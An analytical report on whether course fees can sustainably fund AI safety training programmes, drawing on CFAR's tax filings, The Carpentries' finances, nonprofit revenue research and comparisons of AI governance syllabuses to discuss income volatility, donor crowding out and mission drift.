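UK charities have a similar exemption from corporation tax for trade that directly carries out their purpose, as long as they spend the profits on that purpose. They can also do a limited amount of other trade tax-free, and larger charities often run any further trade through a subsidiary company that donates its profits back. Education from a nonprofit body can be exempt from VAT if the body uses any surplus from its courses to continue or improve them. If a course isn't exempt, a VAT-registered charity has to charge 20% VAT, so a price of £550 including VAT would leave it about £458.

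A participant can't normally deduct a workshop fee as a gift, even when the organizer is a charity, because they get a workshop in return. CFAR tells applicants this and offers tax receipts only for separate donations. Under US rules, someone who knowingly pays more than a place is worth may be able to deduct the excess. For example, someone who pays $6,000 for a $4,900 place and intends the rest as a gift could deduct up to $1,100. Similarly, UK charities can't claim Gift Aid (a tax refund worth 25p for each £1 donated) on a course fee. An employer can usually deduct the fee as an ordinary business expense, which is another reason to invoice the employer.

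### A one-page budget check

The check below uses the residential workshop as an example and includes the costs of charging. The organizer should fill in line 2 from past cohorts or from a cautious guess about who will need aid.

| Line | How to work it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Participants | The number likely to attend, not the number of places | 25 |
| 2. Average price paid | Fees after discounts, waivers and refunds, divided by line 1 | $3,533 |
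| 3. Fee income | Line 1 × line 2 | $88,320 |
| 4. Costs per person | Line 1 × marginal cost per person | $37,500 |
| 5. Fixed costs of this run | Rooms, staff pay, planning and travel | $47,150 |
| 6. Costs of charging | Marketing, billing, aid decisions and customer service | $7,180 |
| **7. Result at marginal cost** | Line 3 − lines 4, 5 and 6 | **−$3,510** |
| 8. Share of standing costs | Administration and curriculum development, divided by the number of runs a year | $24,250 |
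| **9. Result at full cost** | Line 7 − line 8 | **−$27,760** |

If line 7 is negative, every run uses donations, and the organizer should find that money before opening applications. If line 7 is positive and line 9 is negative, another run helps the budget, but donors still pay part of the standing costs. Fees support the whole programme only when line 9 is positive.

*Workshop Budget Planning*, a one-page template from the ILA, a library association in Illinois, sets a goal of keeping 10% of revenue. For this workshop that would be about $8,800. The template has no line for staff salaries or overheads, so a workshop could meet the goal and still fall well short of covering its full cost.

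Line 7 would reach zero at an average price of about $3,670, and line 9 at about $4,640. If CFAR ran only two workshops a year, it would need about $5,610 per person to cover the full cost, which is more than the top of its scale. Before announcing a price, an organizer should repeat the check with a fifth fewer participants, and again with several more free places.

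## Whether fee income steadies the budget

The budget check covers one run of a course in a normal year. Many organizers also hope that fees will keep a programme open in a bad year, when a grant ends or a big donor leaves, as happened to AI Safety Camp. Fees help only if they bring in a large share of income, stay fairly steady and don't fall when contributions do.

### How two sources of income combine

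Suppose a programme receives $1 million in an average year, with $900,000 from contributions and $100,000 from fees. If contributions fall by 40% and fees hold steady, it loses $360,000. If it received $500,000 from each source, the same 40% fall in contributions would cost it $200,000.

Fees also go up and down. Portfolio theory, which investors use to choose a mix of assets, has a formula that allows for this:

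*V*² = *s*² × *f*² + (1 − *s*)² × *c*² + 2 × *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*) × *f* × *c*

where *V* is the variation in total income, *f* is the variation in fees, *c* is the variation in contributions and *s* is the share of average income that comes from fees. Variation here means the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) divided by the average, so a variation of 0.4 means that income is typically about 40% above or below its average. The correlation between fees and contributions, *r*, is 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls when the other rises.

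Suppose contributions vary by 40%, fees vary by 20%, and the two are unrelated, so that the last term is zero. If fees are 10% of income,

*V* = √(0.1² × 0.2² + 0.9² × 0.4²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36

and if they are 50% of income,

*V* = √(0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5² × 0.4²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

A programme with no fees would have a variation of 40%. Fees at 10% of income would reduce that only to 36%, while fees at 50% of income would nearly halve the original 40%. The table shows the results under other assumptions about the fees.

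| How fees behave | Variation in total income, fees at 10% | Variation in total income, fees at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Vary by 20%, unrelated to contributions | 36% | 22% |
| Vary by 20%, rise and fall with contributions | 38% | 30% |
| Vary by 40%, unrelated to contributions | 36% | 28% |
| Vary by 40%, rise and fall with contributions | 40% | 40% |
| Vary by 80%, unrelated to contributions | 37% | 45% |

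When fees make up 10% of income, how fee income varies hardly affects the budget. At 50% it matters a lot, and very unsteady fees can leave the programme worse off than relying on donors alone.

These percentages can also make fees look more protective than they are. A programme that adds $100,000 of fees to $900,000 of contributions still loses $360,000 when contributions fall by 40%, though it has a bit more money left afterwards.

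AI safety fees and donations may fall together. Several of the field's largest donors made their money in technology. Open Philanthropy's main funder co-founded Facebook, and the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund was a founding engineer of Skype. A slump in the technology industry could reduce their giving in the same year that engineers stop paying for workshops and companies stop paying recruiting fees.

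Fees also come with costs that contributions don't have. In the earlier workshop example, a 20% fall in fee income turned a surplus into a loss because the organizer still had to pay for the room and staff. The money left over for the rest of the organization can therefore vary much more than the fees do.

### CFAR's tax filings

CFAR's tax filings are the longest record of fee income at an organization close to AI safety. The figures below come from *Center For Applied Rationality*, a page of the charity's filings on the website of ProPublica, a US news nonprofit. The last column is a share of all revenue, including smaller sources such as rent and sales.

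| Year | Program service revenue | Contributions | Fees as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $20,000 | $70,493 | 22.1% |
| 2013 | $214,544 | $346,064 | 38.3% |
| 2014 | $84,147 | $857,842 | 8.9% |
| 2015 | $243,914 | $661,491 | 26.9% |
| 2016 | $252,193 | $1,724,513 | 12.7% |
| 2017 | $306,313 | $1,792,753 | 14.5% |
| 2018 | $140,171 | $3,718,665 | 3.6% |
| 2019 | $162,738 | $1,396,587 | 10.4% |
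| 2020 | $483,937 | $1,619,181 | 20.8% |
| 2021 | $25,640 | $4,364,119 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | $27,480 | $11,146,169 | 0.2% |
| 2023 | $12,552 | $8,486,796 | 0.1% |

Fees' share of CFAR's revenue peaked at 38.3% in 2013, partly because donors had given so little. CFAR was not financially secure that year. It spent $83,797 more than it received and finished the year with net assets of $3,727. By 2017 fee income was 43% higher, but its share of revenue had fallen by more than half because contributions had grown five-fold. A programme that aims for a high fee share could therefore reach its target because it lost donors.

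From 2013 to 2019, fees averaged about $201,000 a year and varied by 0.38 of that average. Contributions averaged about $1.5 million a year and varied by 0.75 of that average. The correlation between them was close to zero (−0.13). Fees made up 12% of the combined average, so by the formula, total income varied by 0.65 of its average, compared with 0.75 for contributions alone.

If fees had equaled contributions and varied as they did, the figure would have been about 0.40. But CFAR would have needed 7.5 times as much fee income, which is about 385 people a year paying the full $3,900, or enough to fill 15 workshops.

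Even the modest improvement to 0.65 probably overstates how much fees steadied income. Contributions were growing, and the calculation counts growth as variation, although growth is not a problem for an organization. Contributions also included a large one-off grant in 2018. CFAR's informal overview of its finances mentions $800,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the down payment on a venue in Bodega Bay. The next table removes both effects, measuring variation from a straight-line trend instead of from the average.

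| Variation, 2013–2019 | Fees | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Around the average | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Around a straight-line trend | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Around a trend, without the venue grant | 0.41 | 0.46 |

After these adjustments, CFAR's fees were barely steadier than its contributions. The correlation is also unreliable, because seven years of data are consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7, and leaving out 2018 changes the estimate from −0.13 to 0.39.

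The filings also cover more than the workshops. CFAR was the legal home of LessWrong, an online forum, and of SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for students, all of which raised their own money. CFAR's overview leaves them out and gives revenue of about $2.2 million for 2018, compared with $3.9 million in the filing. Fees were about 6% of the overview's total and 3.6% of the filing's.

### The jump in 2020

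CFAR's fee income tripled to $483,937 in 2020, which is odd for a provider of residential workshops in the first year of the pandemic. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year shows only $1,393 in travel spending. The return lists almost all of the fee income as revenue from the main workshops and gives no reason for the increase.

Some of the money probably came from earlier activity. At the end of 2019, CFAR held $58,245 in advance payments and expected about $215,000 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as reimbursement for two AI safety programmes. If CFAR recorded both amounts as workshop revenue in 2020, they would account for about $273,000 of the $321,000 increase. This is a guess, since the filing has a separate line for expense reimbursements, but it explains the increase better than a surge in demand would.

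If the guess is right, much of CFAR's fee income in its best year for fees came from another nonprofit that itself relied on donors. Such fees count as earned income, but they would stop if the donations funding them stopped.

The later figures are even less useful for judging paid workshops. CFAR stopped running its regular workshops, and the four it held in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022 were free. The totals in its filings grew because they included Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, which received most of the money. By 2023 most of the best-paid people in CFAR's filing worked for Lightcone, while Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, received $23,482. The $457,253 of rent that year probably came mostly from Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley. So a fee share of 0.1% doesn't show that CFAR tried to sell workshops and failed.

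### When the donors and the customers know each other

CFAR lost a major donor during this period. Open Philanthropy had given CFAR a renewal grant of $1 million over two years, mainly because it believed the workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their connections with the movement. From 2016 to 2019 it gave CFAR about $500,000 a year, more than twice CFAR's average fee income in those years. It then decided not to continue this general support and recommended a final grant of $375,000 for 2020.

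CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020. Fees at their 2019 level would have paid for about six weeks of spending. Its savings and expected funds, about $1.4 million in all, would have lasted about 12 months if workshop income had stayed similar to the year before. The reserve therefore protected CFAR much more than the fees did, although it was short of the 18 months CFAR aimed for.

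Salamon's account of those years in *What's going on at CFAR?* suggests another weakness, which is that workshop income and donations may both have depended on CFAR's reputation in much the same community. Salamon says a large majority of donations came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. A significant part of the workshop income came from people in effective altruism, who had heard that the workshops would make them better at doing good. Salamon gives no figures for either group.

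CFAR's fees and contributions could both have depended on its reputation, even though the correlation between them was near zero from 2013 to 2019. While its reputation held, fees could vary with the number of workshops and contributions with the timing of large grants. If the community had lost confidence in CFAR, both would probably have fallen. An AI safety course that sells places mainly to people already in the field would have the same problem, but one that sold to banks or hospitals would not.

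### The restarted CFAR

CFAR no longer markets its workshops as a way to help with AI risk. In the 2025 fundraiser, Salamon wrote that CFAR did not yet have a proven plan for becoming financially sustainable. Salamon guessed that CFAR would manage, but intends to close it rather than return to the old approach if the new one doesn't bring in enough money.

On Manifund, CFAR lists $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the second quarter of 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor in the third. Together, these gifts were more than three times the fee income of the 25-person workshop in the earlier example. By the time of the fundraiser, CFAR had about $129,000 left, enough for four months. It estimated it needed another $200,000 in donations to reach the end of 2026 comfortably, and set a basic target of $125,000.

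Salamon later reported that the fundraiser fell short of its goal. The donations still helped pay for the workshops in January and September 2026.

CFAR also earns money by renting out its venue in Bodega Bay. For 2026 it expected about $200,000 from outside bookings after cleaning fees, slightly more than two full workshops would bring in. But the mortgage, repairs and other venue costs would come to about $285,000. Using the venue for its own programmes would save CFAR $35,000 to $65,000, leaving a net cost of $20,000 to $50,000.

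The rent is a third source of income, but not a very independent one. Groups that have used the venue include the incubator Surplus and the writing residency Inkhaven, both linked to the same community. If donations fell, such groups might cancel their retreats, and CFAR would still have to pay the mortgage. The building is probably more useful as a reserve. Salamon estimates that selling it would cover a few years of operating expenses, though CFAR would prefer to keep it.

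### The Carpentries

The Carpentries, which trains researchers in coding, gets much more of its income from customers, mainly through annual memberships. One membership can bring in far more than one person's workshop fee. The table combines figures from The Carpentries' *2020 Financial Report* and *Annual Report 2024*. The 2019 expenses are an estimate based on the 22% increase it reported for 2020.

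| | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberships | $957,783 | $638,616 | $812,653 |
| Grants and sponsorships | $1,645,482 | $1,191,842 | $204,950 |
| Total income | About $2.76 million | $2,146,526 | $1,201,095 |
| Total expenses | About $1.52 million | $1,859,716 | $1,415,691 |
| Memberships as share of income | 35% | 30% | 68% |

In 2020 The Carpentries' membership income fell by a third, and its grants and sponsorships fell by 28%. It blamed the pandemic for the overall fall in income. Part of the drop in grants may reflect when foundations paid, since a multi-year grant can arrive all at once, but memberships did not make up for it. At the start of 2021 The Carpentries had enough unrestricted money for less than two months of expenses, below its goal of three. It had also received about $178,000 through a US government loan scheme for employers. It expected not to have to repay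 this money but was keeping it in reserve until it knew.

The longer record is more favourable to fees. Between 2019 and 2024, The Carpentries' grants and sponsorships fell by 88%, while its memberships fell by only 15%. Without the memberships, it could hardly have survived in anything like its present form. This is the best example here of fee income protecting a training organization. The fees made up a large share of its income and came from institutions that can renew every year.

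Fee income still gave the budget only partial protection. The Carpentries reported that its income covered 51% of its expenses in 2023. It then cut spending by 37%, mostly by reducing staff, but still spent about $215,000 more than it received in 2024.

It also tracks what it calls operating reliance, the percentage of expenses covered by income from its programmes. This was 46% in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Most of the increase in 2024 came from the spending cuts. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, programme income in 2024 would have covered only about 44% of it.

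The Carpentries will probably save some money now that it is independent. Until February 2025 it operated through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handled its legal and financial administration for a percentage of its income. The sponsor's fees came to $101,215 in 2024, almost half of that year's deficit. The saving will probably be smaller than that fee total, because the organization now has to do the sponsor's work itself or pay someone else to do it. The Carpentries' *One Year Independent* (2026) also credits independence with giving it more freedom as funding conditions change.

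### Studies of other nonprofits

Two organizations are too few to show what usually happens, but researchers have looked for a general pattern in the accounts of thousands of nonprofits. They often measure how concentrated an organization's income is by squaring each source's share and adding the squares. A score of 1 means all income comes from one source, and a lower score means a more even mix. Counting only fees and contributions, CFAR scored about 0.53 in 2013 and 0.93 in 2018. Its more even mix in 2013 did not mean healthier finances, since it had $3,727 of net assets that year and $2.7 million in 2018.

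In their Nonprofit Quarterly article *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, Mark Hager and Chia-Ko Hung illustrate the case for a mix of income sources by comparing an organization that gets all its money from government contracts with one that gets half from contracts and half from private grants. Losing the contracts could force the first to close, but the second might survive. They also give a case against diversifying, since a new source of income can be risky too.

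A 2019 meta-analysis of about 40 studies by Hung and Hager found that nonprofits with more diversified income were in slightly better financial health on average. With an average effect this small, diversification could easily make no difference to some groups of organizations or leave them worse off.

Individual studies disagree. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* describes research in which nonprofits that relied mainly on donations had more volatile finances. The researchers recommended adding grants and investment or earned income. But they also found that an organization's size mattered more than its mix of income, which puts a course with two employees at a disadvantage.

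*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tests portfolio theory's prediction that a more diversified nonprofit will have steadier but lower income, and concludes that this trade-off should not be taken for granted. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 US organizations from 2003 to 2020 and finds that diversification harmed their financial health.

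An ambulance service or a disaster charity is very different from a course provider, so the result may not carry over. In a dissertation on how nonprofits get through recessions, Choi found that some sources of income steadied budgets better than others and that the benefit of diversifying depended on the services an organization provided. So a course provider's choice of customer probably matters more than its number of income sources.

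The usual measure has a further weakness for AI safety programmes, because the main danger for many of them is losing a donor. If researchers count all donations as one source, an organization with ten unrelated donors looks as concentrated as an organization with one. Suppose a programme has four equal donors whose gifts each vary independently by 40%. Its total income varies by only 20%, slightly less than in the example where half the income came from steady fees. Finding three more donors might therefore steady a programme's income as much as building a large fee business. However, the field has few big donors, and they often consult each other or respond to the same news.

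### Whether fees drive donors away

The formula treats average contributions as given, but donors may react to the fees. Some may give less because the programme seems to need their money less. Others may give more because they see paying customers as a sign that the course is worth something. Economists call the first reaction crowding out and the second crowding in.

The best-known estimates concern government grants, not fees. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by 64 cents on average in experiments. In nonexperimental studies, giving rose by 6 cents. The experiments isolate the effect better, but people dividing small sums in a laboratory may notice a change in government support that an ordinary donor would miss.

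AI safety donors are more like the people in the experiments in this respect. A programme officer who reads a grant application will see the expected fee income and may subtract it from the grant. This crowding out can make a budget steadier, because the grant rises again when fees fall, so the correlation *r* is negative. But charging then raises less money than the organizer expected.

Suppose a new workshop brings in $100,000 in fees at the earlier average price of $3,680. At a marginal cost of $1,500 per person, about $59,000 is left for fixed costs. If donors reduced their gifts by 64 cents for each dollar of fees, the programme would lose $64,000 in contributions and be worse off even before paying for the room. It would keep the whole $59,000 only if donors gave as much as before.

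Attendees can also treat the fee as a donation, as some of CFAR's past customers did. If they would otherwise have given the $3,900 to another AI safety organization, paying CFAR didn't increase the field's total funding.

CFAR's figures for 2013 to 2019 show no clear crowding out, but seven years are too few to detect it. A programme with only two or three main funders can ask them directly, before it announces a price, whether they would reduce their grants.

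## How paying customers can change what is taught

People who pay for a course influence its content even if nobody asks their opinion, because they can stop buying it. Over several years this can lead to mission drift, in which an organization's work gradually moves away from its stated purpose.

### How a syllabus drifts

Suppose an AI safety organization has enough staff to run 12 courses a year, each lasting 30 hours. All 12 are about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments could do about it. Twenty people attend each course and pay $200 each, so a course brings in $4,000. Then a bank asks for a course on complying with AI regulations and sends 20 employees at $800 each, which brings in $16,000.

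The organizers notice that they earn $12,000 more each time they replace a safety course with a compliance course. They replace one in the first year and a total of six by the end of the third. By then, their income has risen from $48,000 to $120,000, and they spend 180 hours a year teaching about catastrophic risk instead of 360.

Then a teacher leaves, and the organization hires a lawyer who can teach compliance. The remaining safety courses change too, because the organizers hope the bank's employees will take them next. They drop a poorly reviewed session on whether companies should stop building more powerful models and add one on writing a company AI policy. Each decision is sensible on its own, and nobody decides to abandon the mission, but going back would now mean replacing staff as well as courses.

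Manifund argues that the goals of both nonprofits and for-profits tend to drift towards their incentives. It still recommends earning revenue where possible, partly because customers can react within days, while fundraising cycles last three to 12 months. Quick reactions are useful for finding out whether a facilitator explains things clearly, but much less so for judging whether a course covers the risks that matter most to the public. For instance, an employer that buys training to meet the EU's AI literacy duty has little reason to pay for more than the duty requires.

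### Funding the old course or replacing it

Income from a paid course can also help fund the original one. In 1983 the economist Estelle James described how nonprofits pay for activities they value by taking on profitable ones they value less.

The table continues the example of the 12 courses. In one case, the organization hires new teachers for the compliance course and uses the surplus to run the safety course two more times. In the other, it moves its existing teachers to the compliance course.

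| | Before | Paid course funds the old one | Paid course replaces some of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on catastrophic risk | 360 | 420 | 240 |
| Hours on compliance | 0 | 210 | 120 |
| Share on catastrophic risk | 100% | 67% | 67% |

The share falls to 67% in both cases, but the first organization teaches more about catastrophic risk than before and the second teaches a third less. An organization that wants to detect drift therefore has to track hours as well as percentages.

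The first case also requires the surplus to reach the safety course, but it could easily go to a bigger office or a marketing manager for the compliance course. The organizers can reduce this risk by deciding how to spend the surplus before they sell any places.

### Three courses compared

One free course and two paid certificates show how much the content of AI governance training varies. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course of about 40 hours, split into six units. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. The syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* starts with how to evaluate claims about the most advanced models. Later units cover races between developers, concentration of power and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The readings on BlueDot Impact's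 page for the second unit include a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and an article on how China views AI risks. In the last unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants consider what they will do themselves.

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate comes from the IAPP, a professional association whose other three certifications are all in privacy. The exam costs $799, or $649 for members, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Non-members also pay $250 to maintain the certificate for two years, for a total of $1,049 before any training. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study and lists 13 topics in four groups: the foundations of AI governance, laws and standards, developing AI, and using it.

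The Cloud Security Alliance, a membership organization for the cloud security industry, developed the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate with Northeastern University. The alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists a price of $795 for ten training modules and two exam attempts. According to its *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025), the curriculum takes account of standards from the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO.

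The table places each unit, topic or module in one category, based on its title and published description.

| | BlueDot Impact | AIGP | TAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | $799 for the exam, plus $250 maintenance (non-members) | $795 with training and exam |
| Frontier AI, its largest risks and public policy | 5 of 6 units (83%) | None by name | None by name |
| Law, compliance and governance inside organizations | None | 12 of 13 topics (92%) | 1 of 10 modules (10%) |
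| Security, privacy and monitoring | None | None by name | 5 of 10 modules (50%) |
| General AI knowledge and ethics | None | 1 of 13 topics (8%) | 4 of 10 modules (40%) |
| The participant's next steps | 1 of 6 units (17%) | None | None |

Catastrophic risk would fit best into TAISE's seventh module, an introduction to AI safety and security. Learning Tree's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, a training company's page for a three-day version of the course, describes this module as explaining the difference between safety and security and the challenges of securing generative AI. If every module got equal time, this one would take a little over two hours, compared with 30 to 35 hours for BlueDot's five units on frontier AI. Each TAISE module accounts for six of the 60 exam questions, and the pass mark is 80%, so a candidate could get all six questions on safety and security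 wrong and still pass.

These categories are rough. The AIGP's legal topics could include catastrophic risk, since the EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable models, and the AIGP exam may not give the 13 topics equal weight. Parts of BlueDot's five units are about ordinary politics, such as Britain's influence on AI policy. But the gap is large enough that categorizing a few topics differently wouldn't close it.

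For some customers, the paid certificates are more useful than BlueDot's course. A hospital that wants to check how an AI supplier handles patient data would get more from either certificate, since BlueDot tells applicants that its course is not about corporate compliance.

### Did the fees cause the difference?

The comparison can't show that fees shaped any of these syllabuses, because each organization's purpose may explain both what it teaches and what it charges. The IAPP and the Cloud Security Alliance came to AI from privacy and cloud security, and would probably teach much the same things if a donor paid. BlueDot's founders wanted to prepare people for advanced AI and raised money from donors who shared that aim.

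Other courses show no simple link between fees and content. Lens Academy and OpenAI Academy are both free, but Lens Academy concentrates on misaligned superintelligence while OpenAI Academy teaches people to use AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation charges for a summer school on its own research subject. Even TAISE is not purely commercial, since the Cloud Security Alliance thanks donors in *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership* for helping to expand access and train nonprofit staff.

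Better evidence would come from comparing one provider's syllabus before and after it started charging, and checking whether similar courses that stayed free changed in the same way. Free courses change too. In July 2026 BlueDot Impact described its governance course as taking 25 hours and recommended taking another of its courses first. By November the course took 40 hours and BlueDot no longer made that recommendation. If BlueDot had introduced a fee that autumn, an observer might have attributed the changes to the fee.

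### What happened at colleges and lenders

American liberal arts colleges aim to give students a broad education instead of training them for a particular job, and most rely heavily on tuition. Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac (1996) followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, when more students wanted degrees that led directly to jobs. Many of the colleges added vocational and professional programmes, although this went against what people in higher education expected of them. Students' changing preferences and local economic conditions helped predict which colleges changed. The changes did not harm enrolment or survival, and often helped.

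This is close to the mechanism in the bank example, and suggests the market can reward drift. But all of the colleges charged tuition, so the study can't show what they would have taught if donors had paid for everything. Some of the new programmes may also have saved colleges, and their philosophy departments, from closing.

Later counts suggest that the change continued. In 1990 the economist David Breneman counted the colleges that still awarded a substantial share of their degrees in liberal arts subjects, and found 212. When Vicki Baker, Roger Baldwin and Sumedha Makker repeated the count in 2012, only 130 of those 212 still qualified. Counting degrees by subject is crude, but it let outsiders measure a change they could not have seen in any one college's brochure.

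Paying customers can also change who attends. American public research universities charge students from other states much higher tuition than local students. Ozan Jaquette, Bradley Curs and Julie Posselt (2016) studied these universities over about a decade and found that as a university's share of out-of-state students grew, its share of low-income students tended to fall. Something else, such as a change in the university's ambitions, could have caused both changes. Something similar could still happen in an AI safety course if company employees who pay full price fill places that students on fee waivers would otherwise have taken.

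Drift is not inevitable. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) looked for it among 379 microfinance institutions in 74 countries. These institutions make small loans to poor people, and one that moves towards richer customers usually makes bigger loans, so the study mainly used average loan size to detect drift. Loans had not grown across the industry, but lenders with higher average profits and costs tended to make bigger ones. So a lender could charge its customers and keep serving poor people, though some lenders probably did drift. Loan size is only an indirect sign of whom a lender serves, and a course provider can check for drift more directly by counting its teaching hours.

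### Gradient Institute

Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit founded in 2019, does AI safety research and provides training. It has worked with the UK AI Security Institute on detecting what AI models can do before those abilities become visible, and has published a method for analysing the risks of several AI agents working together.

Gradient Institute's courses are more practical than its research. Its *Education & Resources* offers courses on how AI works for people without a technical background, workshops on AI governance, and a programme that prepares large organizations to train their own staff. Organizations can also get regular updates on new AI capabilities and risks, with follow-up sessions. It has also advertised courses, lasting from two hours to a full day, on how large language models go wrong and how companies can control the risks, which it lists as inaccurate results,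 bad behaviour, and privacy and security problems.

Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* records 45 education sessions that year and more than 4,500 people reached through talks, workshops and courses. Many of them paid nothing. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded eight webinars for more than 350 people from over 140 nonprofits, as well as three online modules.

Gradient doesn't break down its income in its report, so the share that comes from training is unknown. CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026), which draws on Australian public registers, gives total revenue of A$2.0 million for 2023, of which A$230,000 came from government. The rest could include training fees, consulting, research grants and gifts. The standard accounts for the charity regulator, the ACNC, wouldn't show the training share either, because ACNC guidance puts fees for services on the same line as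 sales, some rent and certain grants.

Gradient shows that an AI safety organization can sell practical training and still do research on more advanced systems. Without its income figures, we can't tell whether the training funds the research, takes staff time away from it, or roughly covers its own costs. Comparing the staff hours spent on training and research since 2019 would be more informative than the list of courses.

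Gradient says it is independent of the AI industry and sells no AI products. Google.org's funding does not disprove this, and nothing in the report suggests that Google chose the content. But Google.org is also funding Gradient's new AI literacy programme in 2026, so a large part of Gradient's public education now depends on an AI company's charity. That dependence would be a concern whether the money came as fees or grants.

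### AI companies as customers

An AI company that bought training would probably want its engineers to learn how to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and follow the company's own safety policy. An AI safety trainer would be happy to teach much of this. The public also benefits if the course helps the company catch a dangerous model before release.

A course provider and a company paying for training are more likely to disagree about topics that could cost the company money. The first unit of BlueDot's governance course includes a section called "Beyond Corporate Promises", and the fifth covers when, if ever, anyone should slow down frontier AI development. Some people at an AI company would welcome that discussion, but a manager with a training budget might prefer another session on security.

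Without being asked, a trainer who hopes to renew a contract with a company could drop a case study that criticizes it, or choose one about a competitor instead. The trainer might also hesitate to criticize the company in public or to discourage graduates from working there. Even if the teaching stayed the same, a regulator might reasonably doubt the trainer's advice about that company.

Medical education offers some evidence that funders can influence what is taught. In the 1980s Marjorie Bowman analysed two courses for doctors on the same class of heart drugs, each funded by a different manufacturer, and found that each course tended to favour its sponsor's drug. Ashley Wazana's 2000 review of research on doctors and the drug industry also found that sponsored courses gave more prominence to the sponsor's products. The drug companies were sponsoring courses rather than buying training,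 and Bowman studied only two courses. But an AI company that pays for its own staff's training would have at least as much control, since it can specify the content in a contract.

A free course has some of the same incentives. BlueDot's list of where its alumni work begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A course that wants these companies to hire its graduates has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they never pay it. Fees would add to that pressure, especially if staff salaries depended on them.

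The trainer would reduce the risk to the public course by selling the company a separate course on the company's own procedures. The contract could also give the trainer the final decision on content and the right to criticize the company. If the company refuses these terms, the trainer learns before taking any money that the company may want to control what is taught.

### Donors steer too

Defenders of fees can reply that any source of money can influence what is taught. A grantmaker can ask for more technical content or fewer beginners, and a programme that depends on one grantmaker risks money troubles like AI Safety Camp's if it refuses.

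CFAR is a more complicated example, because it had both paying customers and donors who cared about AI safety. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon describes how this affected the workshops from 2012 to 2020. She thought the participants most worth her attention were mainly those who might do good AI safety work, donate, organize other alumni or spread the group's culture. She was much less interested in people with unfamiliar skills or ways of doing research. She believes that she and other leaders narrowed the alumni community as a result.

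Participants who paid a fee were still treated partly as a means to something else. Salamon writes that she was frightened about AI risk all the time and attended the workshops partly to make progress on it. She and some of her colleagues shared their donors' priorities, so it is hard to say whether the donors' money changed anything. She gave this account several years later, and other staff may remember it differently.

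CFAR has since changed its ethos, and Salamon says it no longer works backwards from the aim of recruiting people to AI safety. About two-thirds of the workshop is classic material, and the rest is new, mostly on applying the techniques without overriding one's own judgement. Staff no longer present themselves as authorities who deserve payment for what they know. In the most popular activity at the November 2025 workshop, participants took turns directing a partner for about ten minutes at a time. Salamon takes this and the relaxed atmosphere as signs that the old problem has gone, though her evidence so far is only that workshop and a tiny pilot.

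Instructors now work very part-time, so most don't rely on CFAR for their income. This makes it easier for Salamon to keep to her plan of closing CFAR rather than going back to the old approach. An organization whose staff would all lose their jobs if it closed may find it much harder to turn down a customer.

Whether CFAR's change is mission drift depends on what one thinks its mission was. A donor who gave money to bring more people into AI safety might regret the change, while a participant who came to learn to reason better might welcome it. An AI safety programme has to write down its purpose before it can judge whether it has drifted.

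Donors and customers also tend to make different mistakes. A donor who supports AI safety wants the public to benefit but may be wrong about what to teach, and a few such donors can influence the whole field. Customers are better at noticing when a course wastes their time, but most have no reason to pay for benefits to other people. Having both can help if no single donor or customer is large enough to dictate the syllabus, so a programme funded by one foundation and one AI company would have little protection from either.

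### Safeguards and how to check them

The cheapest safeguard is a public syllabus. It should list the time spent on each topic and the date of the last change, and old versions should stay online. The IAPP already dates its study guide and publishes its list of topics, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes TAISE's course outlines. BlueDot lists its units and readings but asks people to create a free account for the full content. The organizer can check that a syllabus is detailed enough by asking an outsider to work out the hours spent on each topic from the syllabus, then comparing the result with the timetable.

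Limiting the income a programme takes from any one customer protects its ability to refuse changes that customer wants to its courses. Suppose a programme has $100,000 in reserve, and one company's contracts contribute $60,000 a year after the cost of delivering them. The programme could lose that customer and keep its other courses open for more than a year. If the contracts contributed $250,000 a year, it would have less than five months to replace the money. The programme should base the limit on the size of its reserve and set it before a big customer arrives.

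The limit should combine fees and grants from related organizations, so that Google and Google.org would count as one source. It should also cover government departments. CivicGraph individually lists ten federal contracts with Gradient, one of which looks like a duplicate. Without it, Australia's industry department accounts for about two-thirds of their value. Gradient still pressed this department and other government bodies to set up an AI safety institute, which the government announced in November 2025. So relying on one customer doesn't always stop an organization from speaking up, but asking for a new institute is easier than criticizing the department's own work.

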